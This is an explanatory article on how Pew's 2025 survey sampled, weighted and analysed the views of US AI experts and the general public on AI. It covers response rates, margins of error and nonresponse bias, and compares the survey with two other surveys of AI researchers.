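# How Pew's 2025 Survey Compared US AI Experts with the Public

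## The study and its sample of the US public

Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan American organisation that conducts opinion polls and other social research. On 3 April 2025 it published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which compares the views of experts in artificial intelligence (AI) with those of US adults in general. Pew asked both groups what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. A very or somewhat positive effect was expected by 56% of the experts and 17% of the public. Another 35% of the public expected a negative effect, 33% expected an even mix, and 16% were not sure.

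Pew's comparison uses two surveys from the second half of 2024. One went to a random sample of US adults, and 5,410 answered. The other went to people who had published or spoken at any of 21 AI conferences, and 1,013 answered. Pew also commissioned 30 interviews with experts who had taken the survey, and used them for quotations rather than percentages.

The report has five authors. Colleen McClain and Brian Kennedy are senior researchers at Pew, Jeffrey Gottfried and Monica Anderson help run its internet and technology research, and Giancarlo Pasquini, listed last, is a research associate. They describe the work as collaborative and do not say who designed which part, so none of the methods can be credited to Pasquini personally. SSRS, a survey company, did the fieldwork for both surveys, and eight members of Pew's methodology team gave guidance. Three outside advisers, from the Aspen Institute,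 the Brookings Institution and SRI International, commented on the sample design, the questionnaire and a draft.

### From a list of addresses to 5,410 interviews

The United States has no public register of its adult residents, so Pew draws its sample from the US Postal Service's file of residential delivery points. This list, known as the sampling frame, covers 90% to 98% of the population by one estimate. Pew selects households from it at random and mails each one a letter with a small advance payment. The adult in the household whose birthday comes next should answer, a rule that stops the most eager member from volunteering.

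This first survey serves mainly to recruit people for the American Trends Panel (ATP). At the end of it, as Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* explains, Pew invites the person to join this standing panel of roughly 10,000 adults, who regularly take surveys for small payments. Nobody can join without an invitation. Pew has run the ATP since 2014 and adds a new national sample about once a year. It recruited by calling random telephone numbers until 2018, when it switched to mail.

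Each survey of the panel is a numbered wave, and Pew asked the AI questions in Wave 152. It invited 5,961 of its panelists, including every Hispanic man, every non-Hispanic Black man and every non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel. Oversampling these smaller groups, which means including more of their members than their share of the population calls for, gave Pew enough answers to describe them more precisely. Pew sampled the remaining panelists at rates meant to keep the respondents in proportion to the adult population. The target population excluded people in institutions, such as prisons and nursing homes.

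The wave ran from 12 to 18 August 2024. Sixty panelists received invitations on the first day as a trial run, and the other online panelists received theirs on the second. Those who did not respond got up to two reminders by email, and by text message if they had agreed to texts. Panelists who take surveys by telephone received up to six calls. 5,195 people answered online and 215 by phone, in English or Spanish. The phone interviews are only 4% of the total, but they let adults who do not use the internet take part, which matters for a survey about AI. Each respondent could claim between $5 and $15, depending on how hard people like them are to reach.

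Pew then removed five respondents for answering carelessly, by leaving very many questions blank or always choosing the first or last option.

### Two rounds of weighting

The 5,410 people left after these steps are not representative of the US public, because Pew oversampled some groups and because some people are more willing than others to take surveys. Pew corrects for both by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches known facts about the population.

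Suppose, for example, that college graduates are 35% of adults but 50% of a sample. After weighting, each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person (35 ÷ 50) and each non-graduate as 1.3 (65 ÷ 50). If 40% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates welcome some new technology, support is 30% in the raw sample and 27% in the weighted one.

Pew's procedure does this for many characteristics at once, in two rounds. Each panelist starts with a base weight that reflects Pew's chance of recruiting them. In the first round, Pew adjusts these weights until the panel matches a set of benchmarks, which are trusted figures for the population's makeup. This is meant to compensate for people who ignored the recruitment survey or later left the panel. Pew then adjusts for the unequal chances of selection into the wave, which brings the oversampled groups (Hispanic men, Black men and Asian adults) back to their proper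 share. In the second round, after the fieldwork, Pew adjusts the weights of those who completed the survey to match the same benchmarks.

Most of the benchmarks, including age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, and years lived in the United States, come from the Census Bureau's 2022 American Community Survey. Many of them combine traits, so the sample has to match the share of women with degrees, for example, as well as the separate shares of women and degree-holders. The volunteering rate comes from a 2021 federal survey, and the benchmark for voter registration combined with party comes from a 2020 federal survey. Pew uses its own 2024 National Public Opinion Reference Survey for religion, frequency of internet use, and party by race and ethnicity.

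Some respondents get very large weights because few people like them answered. Pew trims the most extreme weights to roughly the 1st and 99th percentiles. Trimming may make the weighted sample match the benchmarks a little less exactly, but it limits how much a few respondents can affect a result.

### How 91% becomes 3%

A response rate is the number of completed interviews divided by the number of people who were, or may have been, eligible. For Wave 152 alone, the rate was 91%, or 5,410 of the 5,961 panelists invited. Of the rest, 397 never logged on or never came to the phone, 107 made contact but answered nothing, 42 broke off partway, and Pew removed five for careless responses.

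But these were all people who had already agreed to take surveys. The fuller measure goes back to the first letter or phone call, and McClain and colleagues report each step:

| Stage | Share who continued | Left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the recruitment survey | 11% | 110 |
| Agreed to join the panel when invited | 73% | 80 |
| Still active when Wave 152 began | 40% | 32 |
| Completed Wave 152 | 91% | 29 |

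Multiplying the four shares (0.11 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.91) gives 0.029, which Pew rounds to a cumulative response rate of 3%. By far the largest loss comes at the first step. The loss at the third step is a little less bad than it looks, because Pew removed some of the members itself. It occasionally retires members of overrepresented groups, such as the highly educated, and it stops inviting anyone who skips the yearly profile survey.

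The AI study's response rates were not unusual for Pew's panel. For Wave 198, which ran two years later, Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports almost identical rates of 92% for the wave and 3% overall.

### The margin of sampling error

Pew puts the margin of sampling error for the whole public sample at plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If Pew drew many random samples the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a percentage within 1.6 points of the method's average result.

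The figure is larger than the textbook one. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and counts equally, the margin is widest for a result of 50%, where it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*). With *n* at 5,410 that comes to 1.3 points. The gap between 1.3 and 1.6 is the price of unequal weights, since a sample that leans heavily on some of its members behaves like a smaller one. Running the formula backwards shows how much smaller: a simple random sample with a margin of 1.6 points would have about 3,750 people. (Because Pew rounds the 1.6, anything from about 3,500 to 4,000 would fit.)

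Margins grow quickly for parts of the sample. The last column below applies the textbook formula to the number of respondents in each group.

| Group | Respondents | Pew's margin (points) | Simple random sample (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5,410 | ±1.6 | ±1.3 |
| Men | 2,689 | ±2.3 | ±1.9 |
| Women | 2,667 | ±2.1 | ±1.9 |
| Ages 18–29 | 763 | ±4.1 | ±3.5 |
| Ages 30–49 | 1,883 | ±2.6 | ±2.3 |
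| Ages 50–64 | 1,342 | ±3.1 | ±2.7 |
| Ages 65 and over | 1,395 | ±2.9 | ±2.6 |

The margin of error is wider for men than for women, even though slightly more men answered. This is probably because of the oversample, which added Hispanic and Black men, whose responses each count for less after weighting.

Sampling error is a minor concern for the headline result. The margin of error is narrower for percentages far from 50, and if weighting reduces precision as much for this result as for the sample overall, the margin around the public's 17% is about 1.2 percentage points.

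### What weighting can and cannot repair

McClain and colleagues warn that the 551 Asian adults in the sample mainly speak English and may not represent Asian adults as a whole. This is a predictable result of interviewing only in English and Spanish. They also warn that question wording and "practical difficulties in conducting surveys" can introduce error that the margin of error doesn't include. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) reports that several studies of polls found total error closer to twice what the stated margin implies.

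The cumulative response rate was 3%, so the obvious concern is nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ in their views from people who do not. Weighting removes one form of it. If young men answer less often than older women, Pew can give each young man's answers more weight. But weighting does little if the young men who answer think differently from those who don't. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) stresses that weighting works only where respondents resemble nonrespondents within each weighting group. Wave 152's benchmarks include no measure of attitudes to technology; the closest is how often people use the internet. If people who distrust technology companies are also less willing to join an online panel, and weighting variables such as age, education and party do not account for the difference, the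 weighted results will make the public look friendlier to AI than it is. The bias could equally run the other way.

Dominitz and Manski also show how much survey estimates depend on that assumption. Let *r* be the response rate and *m* the share of respondents who give some answer. If nothing is known about the people who did not respond, the true share could lie anywhere from *m* × *r*, if none of them would have given that answer, to *m* × *r* + (1 − *r*), if all of them would. With a response rate of 3% and 17% of respondents giving the answer, the range is 0.5% to 97.5%, ignoring the weights, so the survey would provide almost no information about the true share without some assumption about the missing 97%.

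Researchers can check how accurate such panels are, despite the missing 97%, by asking questions whose answers are already known. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a large test of this kind from summer 2021. Pew gave one questionnaire to three panels recruited at random by post, including the ATP, and to three samples of people who had volunteered online. It weighted all six in its usual way and compared them with official figures on 28 subjects, such as employment, health and family life. The random panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points (ranging from 2.3 to 3.0), and the volunteer samples by 5.8.

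That is a good result for panels that most people decline to join. The exception was turnout in the 2020 presidential election, which all three random panels overstated by 8 or 9 points, even though the weights already accounted for two signs of civic engagement, volunteering and voter registration. Civically engaged people also tend to answer surveys, and Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* cites a 2016 study that found the same bias on the ATP.

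A wider review was less favorable. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, pooled 44 studies from 12 countries that had compared such panels with outside benchmarks. The average error was 23% of the benchmark value, and the median was 12%. Small misses produce large errors on this measure when the true percentage is low, so missing a true 2% by one point counts as a 50% error. For a figure of 17%, the average and median would mean errors of about four and two points. Errors were much larger on highly sensitive subjects such as drug use, but opinions about AI are hardly that sensitive.

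Elections offer another check, one closer to opinion. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), found that national polls missed the gap between the presidential candidates by 2.6 points on average, about normal by historical standards. Yet polls understated Republican support for the third presidential election in a row. One reason was that they reached too few Republicans relative to Democrats in Republican-leaning areas. Weighting by region cannot correct this sort of difference within a group.

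SSRS looked for such a pattern on its own panel. After adjusting for demographics, it found no strong evidence that likely Trump voters and likely Harris voters differed in how readily they answered surveys during 2024. That is reassuring about the last step in Pew's process, where 91% responded anyway. SSRS acknowledges that the test cannot detect differences between people who join a panel and people who refuse. On the ATP, most of the loss happens before anyone joins.

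All these tests need a known right answer. Official statistics show how many Americans have jobs or voted, but there are none on what people expect of AI, so the accuracy of the 17% has to be inferred from the panel's record on other subjects. That record suggests an error of a few points, which is larger than the stated margin of error. An error as large as the one on turnout would put the true figure at about 8% or 26%.

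## How Pew found AI experts and got them to answer

Pew drew its public sample from a postal file that lists nearly every home in the country. But Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast, that there is no "master list" of AI experts to sample from. Pew therefore had to decide what would count as a sign of expertise and then build its own list.

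Pew counted someone as an AI expert if they lived in the United States, did work or research related to AI, and had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. A place on a conference program is a reasonable sign of expertise, since a reviewer or organizer has judged the person worth hearing. Conference programs are also public, so Pew could collect names without help from employers or professional societies.

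In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence*, Brian Kennedy explains that Pew wanted its AI experts to include both people with technical knowledge, such as machine learning researchers, and people who work on the business uses, social effects and ethics of AI. Pew left out experts living abroad to make the group easier to compare with the US public.

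### The 21 conferences

Pew consulted its three outside advisers when choosing the conferences, and aimed for as wide a range of perspectives on AI as possible. It published the list unsorted, so the grouping here is approximate, based on the conferences' names and the kinds of event Kennedy mentions. Seventeen took place in 2023 and four, marked below, in 2024.

| Kind | Conferences |
|---|---|
| Technical research | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference; Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), with its affinity groups; Artificial Intelligence Applications and Innovations (2024) |
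| Ethics and social science | AI, Ethics and Society (AIES); Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT); Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms and Optimization; Summit on AI and Democracy |
| Government and law | GovAI; AI and Algorithms in Government (2024); AI and Society: Government Policy and Law, University of Missouri (2024) |
| Health care and finance | NLP Summit Healthcare; AI in Finance Summit New York (2024) |
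| Business and applied technology | Ai4; AI and Big Data Expo North America; AI Hardware and Edge AI Summit; AI and Tech Live; The AI Summit New York; Open Data Science Conference East; Open Data Science Conference West; World Summit AI; World Summit AI Americas |

The list leaves out the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Conference on Learning Representations, which rank with NeurIPS as the leading conferences in machine learning. Pew does not explain the omission, which may matter little because many researchers publish at more than one of the three.

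NeurIPS counts as one conference, but Pew also included nine affinity groups that met at the same site. The groups are for women, queer researchers, Muslims, newcomers to the field, and researchers who are Black, Latinx, Indigenous, North African or from the Global South. Kennedy says Pew was worried about hearing too few perspectives. Its earlier research had found that women and Black and Hispanic workers each hold a smaller share of computing jobs than of US jobs overall, and the affinity groups were a way to reach more of them.

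Recruiting through affinity groups resembles the oversampling in the public survey, except that Pew could not weight the extra people back to their proper share because nobody has reliable figures on the makeup of the field. The effect on the results is probably small. Even with the affinity groups, too few Black and Hispanic experts answered for Pew to report their views separately.

Nine of the 21 conferences are business or applied events, but they probably supplied a smaller share of the experts. Large research conferences publish many papers, most with several authors, and every author in the US was a candidate for Pew's list. A trade conference contributes only its speakers. If the list held 7,000 authors and 1,000 speakers, for example, and 12% of each group answered, the results would rest on 840 authors and 120 speakers. Pew has not published the real split, but two-thirds of those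 who answered work at colleges or universities, which suggests that authors outnumbered speakers.

### From conference programs to email addresses

For each conference, Pew set out to list everyone who had presented or had research in the proceedings, the conference's published collection of papers. Yam called this a "big manual endeavour". The proceedings of AAAI, NeurIPS, FAccT, AIES and many others typically gave each author's name, affiliation and email address. When a conference had no proceedings, or Pew could not get them, Pew used the public list of speakers.

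Pew then removed people outside the United States. It judged location first by a person's organization or email address, and in doubtful cases its researchers checked LinkedIn, personal websites and other public profiles. The survey later asked people where they live, which let Pew identify some of those it had wrongly kept. But Pew had no way to identify people it had wrongly removed, such as someone who lives in Boston but gave a Canadian university as their affiliation.

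Pew then went through the list several times with an email finder service to fill in as many missing addresses as it could. These services usually search public web pages or infer an address from the format an employer uses, so some of the addresses may have been wrong. Pew probably relied on the service more for conference speakers than for authors, since papers often include an email address and speaker lists rarely do. Correct addresses could also have gone out of date, because anyone who qualified through a 2023 conference did so at least nine months before the main round of invitations, long enough for a student to graduate or an engineer to change jobs.

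Last, Pew deleted duplicates, so a professor with ten papers at three conferences got one invitation, the same as a student who was the sixth author of a single paper. This is the right way to survey people rather than papers, but it gives no extra weight to prominence or experience.

Pew ended up with 8,377 names. It found email addresses for 7,933 of them (94.7%) and invited all 7,933 rather than drawing a random sample.

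### Two screening questions

The survey opened with two screening questions, which appear in Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2024). The first asked whether the person's work or research had to do "in any way" with AI, machine learning or similar subjects. The second was "Do you currently live in the United States?" Only people who answered yes to both could continue. Anyone who skipped a question saw one prompt to answer it, and a second skip ended their survey.

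The two questions excluded 29 people. Pew does not say how many worked outside AI, how many lived abroad and how many would not answer.

The words "in any way" make the screening question very easy to pass. A hospital manager who buys diagnostic software, a lawyer who advises on data protection or a salesperson for a chip company could truthfully say yes. The question doesn't cover training, seniority or technical knowledge. As would be expected of people who had published or spoken at an AI conference, nearly everyone passed. In practice, the choice of conferences determined who counted as an expert, and the screening questions mainly removed people included by mistake.

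A stricter test, such as requiring people to build AI systems, would have excluded many of the ethicists, social scientists and policy specialists Pew had picked several of the conferences to reach. But because Pew's definition was broad, the 56% of "AI experts" who expect AI to benefit the country include people who know a great deal about one use of AI and perhaps not much about how the systems work.

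### From the first invitations to the close

SSRS ran the survey online and in English only, and told people it would take about ten minutes. Each person needed a password from their invitation email to log in, which kept out anyone Pew had not invited.

The first invitations went to 200 people on 14 August 2024 and to another 400 the next day. This was a soft launch, a small first release meant to expose problems. Very few people completed the survey, which was a serious problem. McClain and colleagues do not say how many did.

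Pew stopped and waited until the academic year had begun, hoping university researchers would be easier to reach than in August. It also rewrote the invitation to make it more appealing and emphasize the topic more.

On 20 September, five weeks after the soft launch, Pew tested whether paying people would get more of them to complete the survey. It invited 400 people and offered a random half of them a $25 Visa gift card for completing it, while the other half were offered nothing. Because the split was random, Pew could attribute a large enough difference in completions to the card.

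Pew gives no figures for this test, but it says it adopted the gift card because of the results, which implies that more people answered when offered the money. The effect would have had to be fairly large to show up clearly. If 12% of people complete a survey, the 95% margin on the difference between two groups of 200 is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200), or about 6.4 percentage points, so an increase from 12% to 15% could easily have gone unnoticed. Pew may not have required that level of certainty, since it only had to decide whether to spend the money.

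Pew launched the full survey on 3 October, with the gift card now included in the invitation. If the earlier batches did not overlap, 6,933 people received their first invitation that day. Pew emailed reminders on 15, 24 and 29 October to people who had neither finished the survey nor unsubscribed, and closed it on 31 October. The survey officially ran for eleven weeks, but most of the answers must have come in the last four, because Pew had invited at most 1,000 people before October and few of the first 600 had responded.

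It is hard to know which change got more experts to answer, because the season, the wording, the payment and the reminders all differed from the soft launch, and the payment is the only one Pew reports testing separately. Each change could also have affected which experts answered. A payment of $25 for ten minutes probably means more to a graduate student than to an executive, and an invitation that stresses the topic may appeal most to people who already hold strong views on it.

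At the end of the survey, Pew asked respondents whether they would also give an interview, and 57% were willing. Pew and SSRS picked 30 of these volunteers, who each spoke to a moderator on Zoom for about half an hour and received a $100 gift card. The 30 included roughly equal numbers of men and women and of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts, and a mix of job sectors. Fourteen of them (47%) were Black or Hispanic, compared with 7% of the survey's respondents. The quotations in Pew's report therefore show a range of views, but not how common each one is.

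### The 12% response rate

McClain and colleagues account for every name on the list:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 1,013 |
| Refused or broke off partway | 41 |
| Never logged on | 6,850 |
| Not invited, because Pew found no email address | 444 |
| Screened out | 29 |
| Total | 8,377 |

The response rate leaves out the 29 people known to be ineligible and counts everyone else as a possible expert:

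1,013 ÷ (1,013 + 41 + 6,850 + 444) = 1,013 ÷ 8,348 = 12.1%

Pew rounds this to 12%. The rate among the people Pew tried to contact is 1,013 ÷ 7,904, or about 13%. This leaves out the 444 people without an address, who never had a chance to decline. Pew has a good reason to count them, though, because they were on the list of experts and the results do not include their views.

Some of the people who never logged on would have failed the screening questions, so strictly they should not count against the response rate. There cannot have been many, since only 29 (2.8%) of the 1,042 people who either completed the survey or failed the screening were ineligible. If the same share applies to everyone who never logged on or had no address, the response rate rises only to 12.4%.

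About 86% of the people invited never logged on, whereas only 41 refused or gave up partway. The survey's length and content can't have put off people who never opened it. Pew has no separate count of emails that bounced, landed in a spam folder or went to an old address, so it is unclear how many of the 6,850 saw the invitation and ignored it. This matters for nonresponse bias, because people who read an invitation and decide not to take part are more likely than people who miss it by accident to differ in their opinions from those who answer.

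The experts' 12% response rate should be compared with the public survey's cumulative rate of 3%, not with the 91% for Wave 152 alone, because the experts, unlike the Wave 152 panelists, had not already agreed to take surveys. Yam could confuse readers when she says in her interview that Pew "invited 1,000" experts. Pew invited nearly eight times that many, and roughly 1,000 answered.

### What Pew has not published

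The most important missing figures are the numbers of names, invitations and completed surveys for each conference. Without them, nobody outside Pew can tell whether the 1,013 experts came from across the 21 conferences or mostly from one or two.

In its questionnaire, Pew Research Center asked experts how long they had worked on or studied AI, what degree they had, whether they were students and what kind of organization employed them. It did not ask for their field or which conference they had attended. Pew may still be able to work out the conference if each password was unique and it kept a record of where each name came from, but its report gives no results by conference.

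The raw data might allow outsiders to look further, and Pew releases such data for much of its research after a delay. In November 2026, over a year and a half after the report came out, Pew's page of internet and technology datasets listed the August 2024 survey of the public but no survey of AI experts. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Datasets* also includes the public survey, as Wave 152, but it covers only surveys of the panel. Other researchers can therefore reanalyze the public's answers person by person, but they have to rely on the percentages Pew published for the experts.

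## Whom the expert answers represent

In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the study, Brian Kennedy says the surveyed experts' views do not represent those of all AI experts. The results represent only the 1,013 people who responded.

Pew had no benchmarks for the makeup of the field, so it could not weight the experts' answers as it did the public's. Each expert counts equally. Men made up 74% of the experts who responded, so they account for about 74% of every overall result, whatever their true share of the field.

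### Who answered

| Trait | Makeup of the 1,013 experts |
|---|---|
| Gender | 74% men, 21% women |
| Race and ethnicity | 50% Asian, 32% White, 5% Hispanic, 2% Black |
| Age | 40% under 30, 39% aged 30–44, 15% aged 45 or over |
| Education | 86% with a postgraduate degree |
| Student status | 40% current students |
| Main job | 66% at a college or university, 21% at a private company, 4% at a nonprofit, 2% in government, 1% self-employed, 5% not working for pay |
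| Time in AI | 18% under 5 years, 50% from 5 to 9, 22% from 10 to 19, 10% 20 or more |

The experts are a young and academic group. The students and the university employees overlap, since many doctoral students are paid to teach or do research, but Pew has not published the size of the overlap. If every student worked for a university, only 26% of the experts would be university employees who were not students.

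Yam told 80,000 Hours that many graduate students write papers for these conferences, and that AI has few older people anyway. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a PhD student might have time for a survey but the head of a company would not. There is some evidence for this. In the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

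McClain and colleagues warn that the makeup of the expert group may reflect both the sample design and nonresponse. They did not set out to estimate the demographics of the AI workforce, so the 21% figure is not an estimate of the share of women in AI. They are less careful when they say that the shortage of Black and Hispanic respondents "reflects the racial and ethnic makeup of the field", a claim that may well be true but that their survey can't establish.

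The group's youth makes little difference to the headline result. Among experts under 30, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, as did 56% of those aged 30 to 44 and 54% of those 45 or over. Age matters more for some other questions. For example, 50% of the youngest group thought that AI's designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 37% of the oldest.

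### Who was never on the list

Pew built its list from published papers and speaker lists, so it could only find people whose work is public. It could not have invited an engineer who builds fraud detection for a bank but writes no papers and gives no talks, or most people at a company that keeps its research secret. This second group may be growing. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) warn in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that researchers' voices could become harder to hear as companies, whose interests favor secrecy, come to dominate the field.

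The list also misses researchers who published only in journals or at conferences Pew left out, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). This is probably a smaller problem than missing engineers who never publish, because these researchers likely have much in common with the NeurIPS authors Pew included, while the engineers may not.

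Under Pew's rule, a podcast host would count as an AI expert only by having published or spoken at one of the 21 conferences. Knowing a lot about AI, as Wiblin clearly does, is not enough. Yam's statement in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Wiblin would count under Pew's definition shows how the idea of an expert can differ from Pew's list.

### Two other surveys of AI researchers

Other groups also lacked a master list of AI experts and selected them differently. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach from six leading publication venues. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London found experts through AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before formal publication.

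| | Pew | AI Impacts | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of names | Authors and speakers at 21 conferences | Authors at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and two other venues | Authors of AI papers posted from January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Countries | US only | Worldwide | Worldwide (25% of those who gave a country work in the US) |
| Survey dates | August–October 2024 | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
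| People invited | 7,933 | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Answers analyzed | 1,013 | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Stated response rate | 12% | 15% | 7.6% |
| Payment | $25 in the main round | $50 | None |

The response rates are not quite comparable because O'Donovan and colleagues count everyone who started their survey, while Pew counts only people who finished. By Pew's method, the London rate would be 5.3%, or 4.3% without the people the researchers dropped for not ticking the consent form.

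Pew's survey is the smallest of the three, but it is the only one designed to include people who speak about AI but don't write papers. It also covers only the US, which makes its experts easier to compare with the American public. None of the three surveys has a way to reach people who neither speak about AI nor write papers on it.

The London survey gives some support to Pew's main finding. Only 9% of its researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a government survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who classed 20.6% of the scientists and 4.4% of the public as positive about AI. Three teams using three different lists therefore found researchers more optimistic than the public. But the questions differed too much for these surveys to confirm the size of Pew's gap, and their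 agreement doesn't rule out a bias common to all three. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection in their results, and 77% of their respondents work in universities or research organizations.

### The nonresponse objection

The AI Impacts survey is best known for finding that the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from advanced AI. When Grace (2024) summarized the results in an online forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly objected that 85% of the people contacted had not answered. Researchers who see little risk might never have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered differently.

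AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes several replies, and some are better than others. One is that 15% is a respectable rate for such a large mailing. That is true, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased result. The more useful replies concern who answered and why:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have stayed away because of questions about extinction.
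- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Few people left when they saw what the survey was about.
- Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People with a strong prior interest in the subject therefore did not produce that figure.
- AI Impacts looked up details of many people who had not answered. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia at 84%. The second group expected worse outcomes than average, so their absence probably made the results look less alarming.

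Only part of this defense applies to Pew's survey. Pew's respondents also rarely quit once they had started, but Pew rewrote its invitation to emphasize the topic, while AI Impacts had kept the topic vague in its own. McClain and colleagues report no comparison between the people who answered and the people who did not, even though Pew had already gathered many of their employers and email addresses. Pew could at least have checked whether people with university addresses answered more often than people with company addresses.

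The direction of any bias is also harder to guess in Pew's case. Enthusiasts might be more willing to answer a survey about AI, but so might critics who want Pew to hear their complaints.

### What "plus or minus 3.1 points" means here

McClain and colleagues give the expert survey a margin of sampling error of 3.1 percentage points. This is the textbook figure for a simple random sample of 1,013 people:

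1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,013) = 0.031

Pew invited every expert for whom it had an address rather than drawing a random sample, and the results include only those who chose to answer. The formula, however, treats that choice as random, as if an expert's views had no bearing on whether they answered.

It is also unclear which group the margin of error applies to. If the results represent only the 1,013 respondents, as Pew says, there is no sampling error, because Pew has answers from all of them. If they are meant to represent everyone on the list, the margin for a random sample would be slightly smaller, about 2.9 points, because 1,013 is a sizable share of the 8,348 people listed. If they are meant to represent all US AI experts, the margin doesn't account for experts missing from the list.

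The stated margin of 3.1 points is still a useful rough guide to how much chance alone might move a result. But nonresponse could bias a result by just as much. About 88% of the list did not answer, so a result differs from the true figure for the whole list by 0.88 times the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. A difference of only 3.5 points would produce an error of about 3.1 points.

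### How wrong could the results be?

Pew's published figures make it possible to calculate how different the missing experts would have to be to overturn a finding. The calculations here are not Pew's own.

Start with the headline result, the 56% of experts and 17% of the public who expect AI to have a positive effect on the country. About 567 of the 1,013 experts gave a positive answer. For the share on the full list of 8,348 to be only 17%, about 1,419 people would have to be positive, which leaves 852 among the 7,335 who did not answer:

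852 ÷ 7,335 = 11.6%

The gap between the experts and the public would vanish only if about 12% of the nonrespondents were positive about AI. These nonrespondents, who work in AI, would have to be more pessimistic about it than the general public, which is hard to believe. The least optimistic group of experts that Pew reports is women, at 36%. If the nonrespondents had been positive at that same rate, the figure for the full list would still be 38%, more than twice the public's.

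The claim that *most* experts are positive is much weaker. Fewer than half of the experts on the full list would be positive if the share among nonrespondents were below about 49%, only seven points lower than among respondents.

The mix of men and women in the sample also affects the overall figure. Of the men, 63% were positive. If the sample had been half men and half women, with each group's views unchanged, about 50% would have been positive overall. If women had made up only 10% of it, roughly their share of the authors AI Impacts contacted, the figure would have been about 60%. Both figures are far above the public's 17%.

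Results where the experts and the public seem to agree can be more fragile. Among the experts, 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%. But the experts were divided by employer: 60% of those at universities lacked confidence, compared with 39% of those in business. Universities employed 66% of the sample and businesses 21%. Suppose those shares were reversed:

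(21 × 60% + 66 × 39%) ÷ 87 = 44%

That result covers only the two sectors. Including the other 13% of experts, with their views unchanged, gives about 46%. Either way, the gap between experts and the public grows from four points to between 13 and 15, and "both groups distrust AI companies" would no longer be a fair summary.

Nobody knows whether the reversed shares are closer to the truth. The calculation also assumes that business people who never publish or speak would answer like the 200 or so in the sample, and they might not. Still, the apparent agreement about companies depends heavily on Pew's sample having three times as many academics as business people.

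### The 30 interviews

The survey included about 20 Black and 50 Hispanic experts, too few for Pew to report separately. Pew partly addressed this gap with 30 follow-up interviews. SSRS sent Pew the volunteers' ID numbers and demographic details, and Pew chose whom to contact. Seven interviewees were Black and seven were Hispanic, so Pew interviewed roughly a third of the Black experts in its survey.

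Four professional moderators ran the interviews, which covered regulation, AI's effect on society, bias in AI, and who is represented among its designers. SSRS matched each expert with a moderator of the same race or ethnicity. Pew doesn't explain why, but the likely aim was to help experts talk openly about bias and representation.

Four Pew researchers then reviewed the recordings and drew up a coding scheme, a set of labels for the themes that came up. All four coded the same transcript separately, then compared their results, refined the scheme and divided up the remaining transcripts. Pew does not report how often the four agreed, but this matters less because it used the codes to find quotations, not to count opinions.

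The interviews add detail that a multiple-choice question can't. One Black expert described asking an AI system for a picture of a Black family at a table and getting a series of images in which everyone looked biracial. But Pew did not fact-check what the experts said. Every interviewee had also completed the survey, so the interviews include no one from the 88% who did not.

### How "experts" became "Silicon Valley"

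In the 80,000 Hours interview, Yam says of the surveyed experts that "you can't claim they are representative" of all AI experts. The show's written introduction leaves out this caution. In it, Wiblin says the public holds many beliefs about AI that are "virtually nonexistent in Silicon Valley", and he calls the experts the people "building these systems" and "building the future".

Pew's sample does not represent Silicon Valley well. Only 21% of the experts worked for a private company, and they could work anywhere in the United States. Some of the others study AI's ethics or its effects on society and may never have built an AI system. "Virtually nonexistent" is too strong in any case, since 15% of the experts, and 10% of those in business, expected AI to have a negative effect on the country.

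The change of label can also mislead readers about why the experts are optimistic. A job in the industry seems to explain little of their optimism, since 75% of the university experts expected to benefit personally from AI, nearly as many as the 80% in business. In the interview, however, Wiblin suggests that experts may expect to benefit because their industry pays so well.

The label is even more misleading on trust. In the introduction, Wiblin sums up one point of agreement as "nobody trusts the government or companies to regulate this". But only 39% of the experts who worked in business, the closest group Pew has to Silicon Valley, said they had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

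## Comparing the two sets of answers

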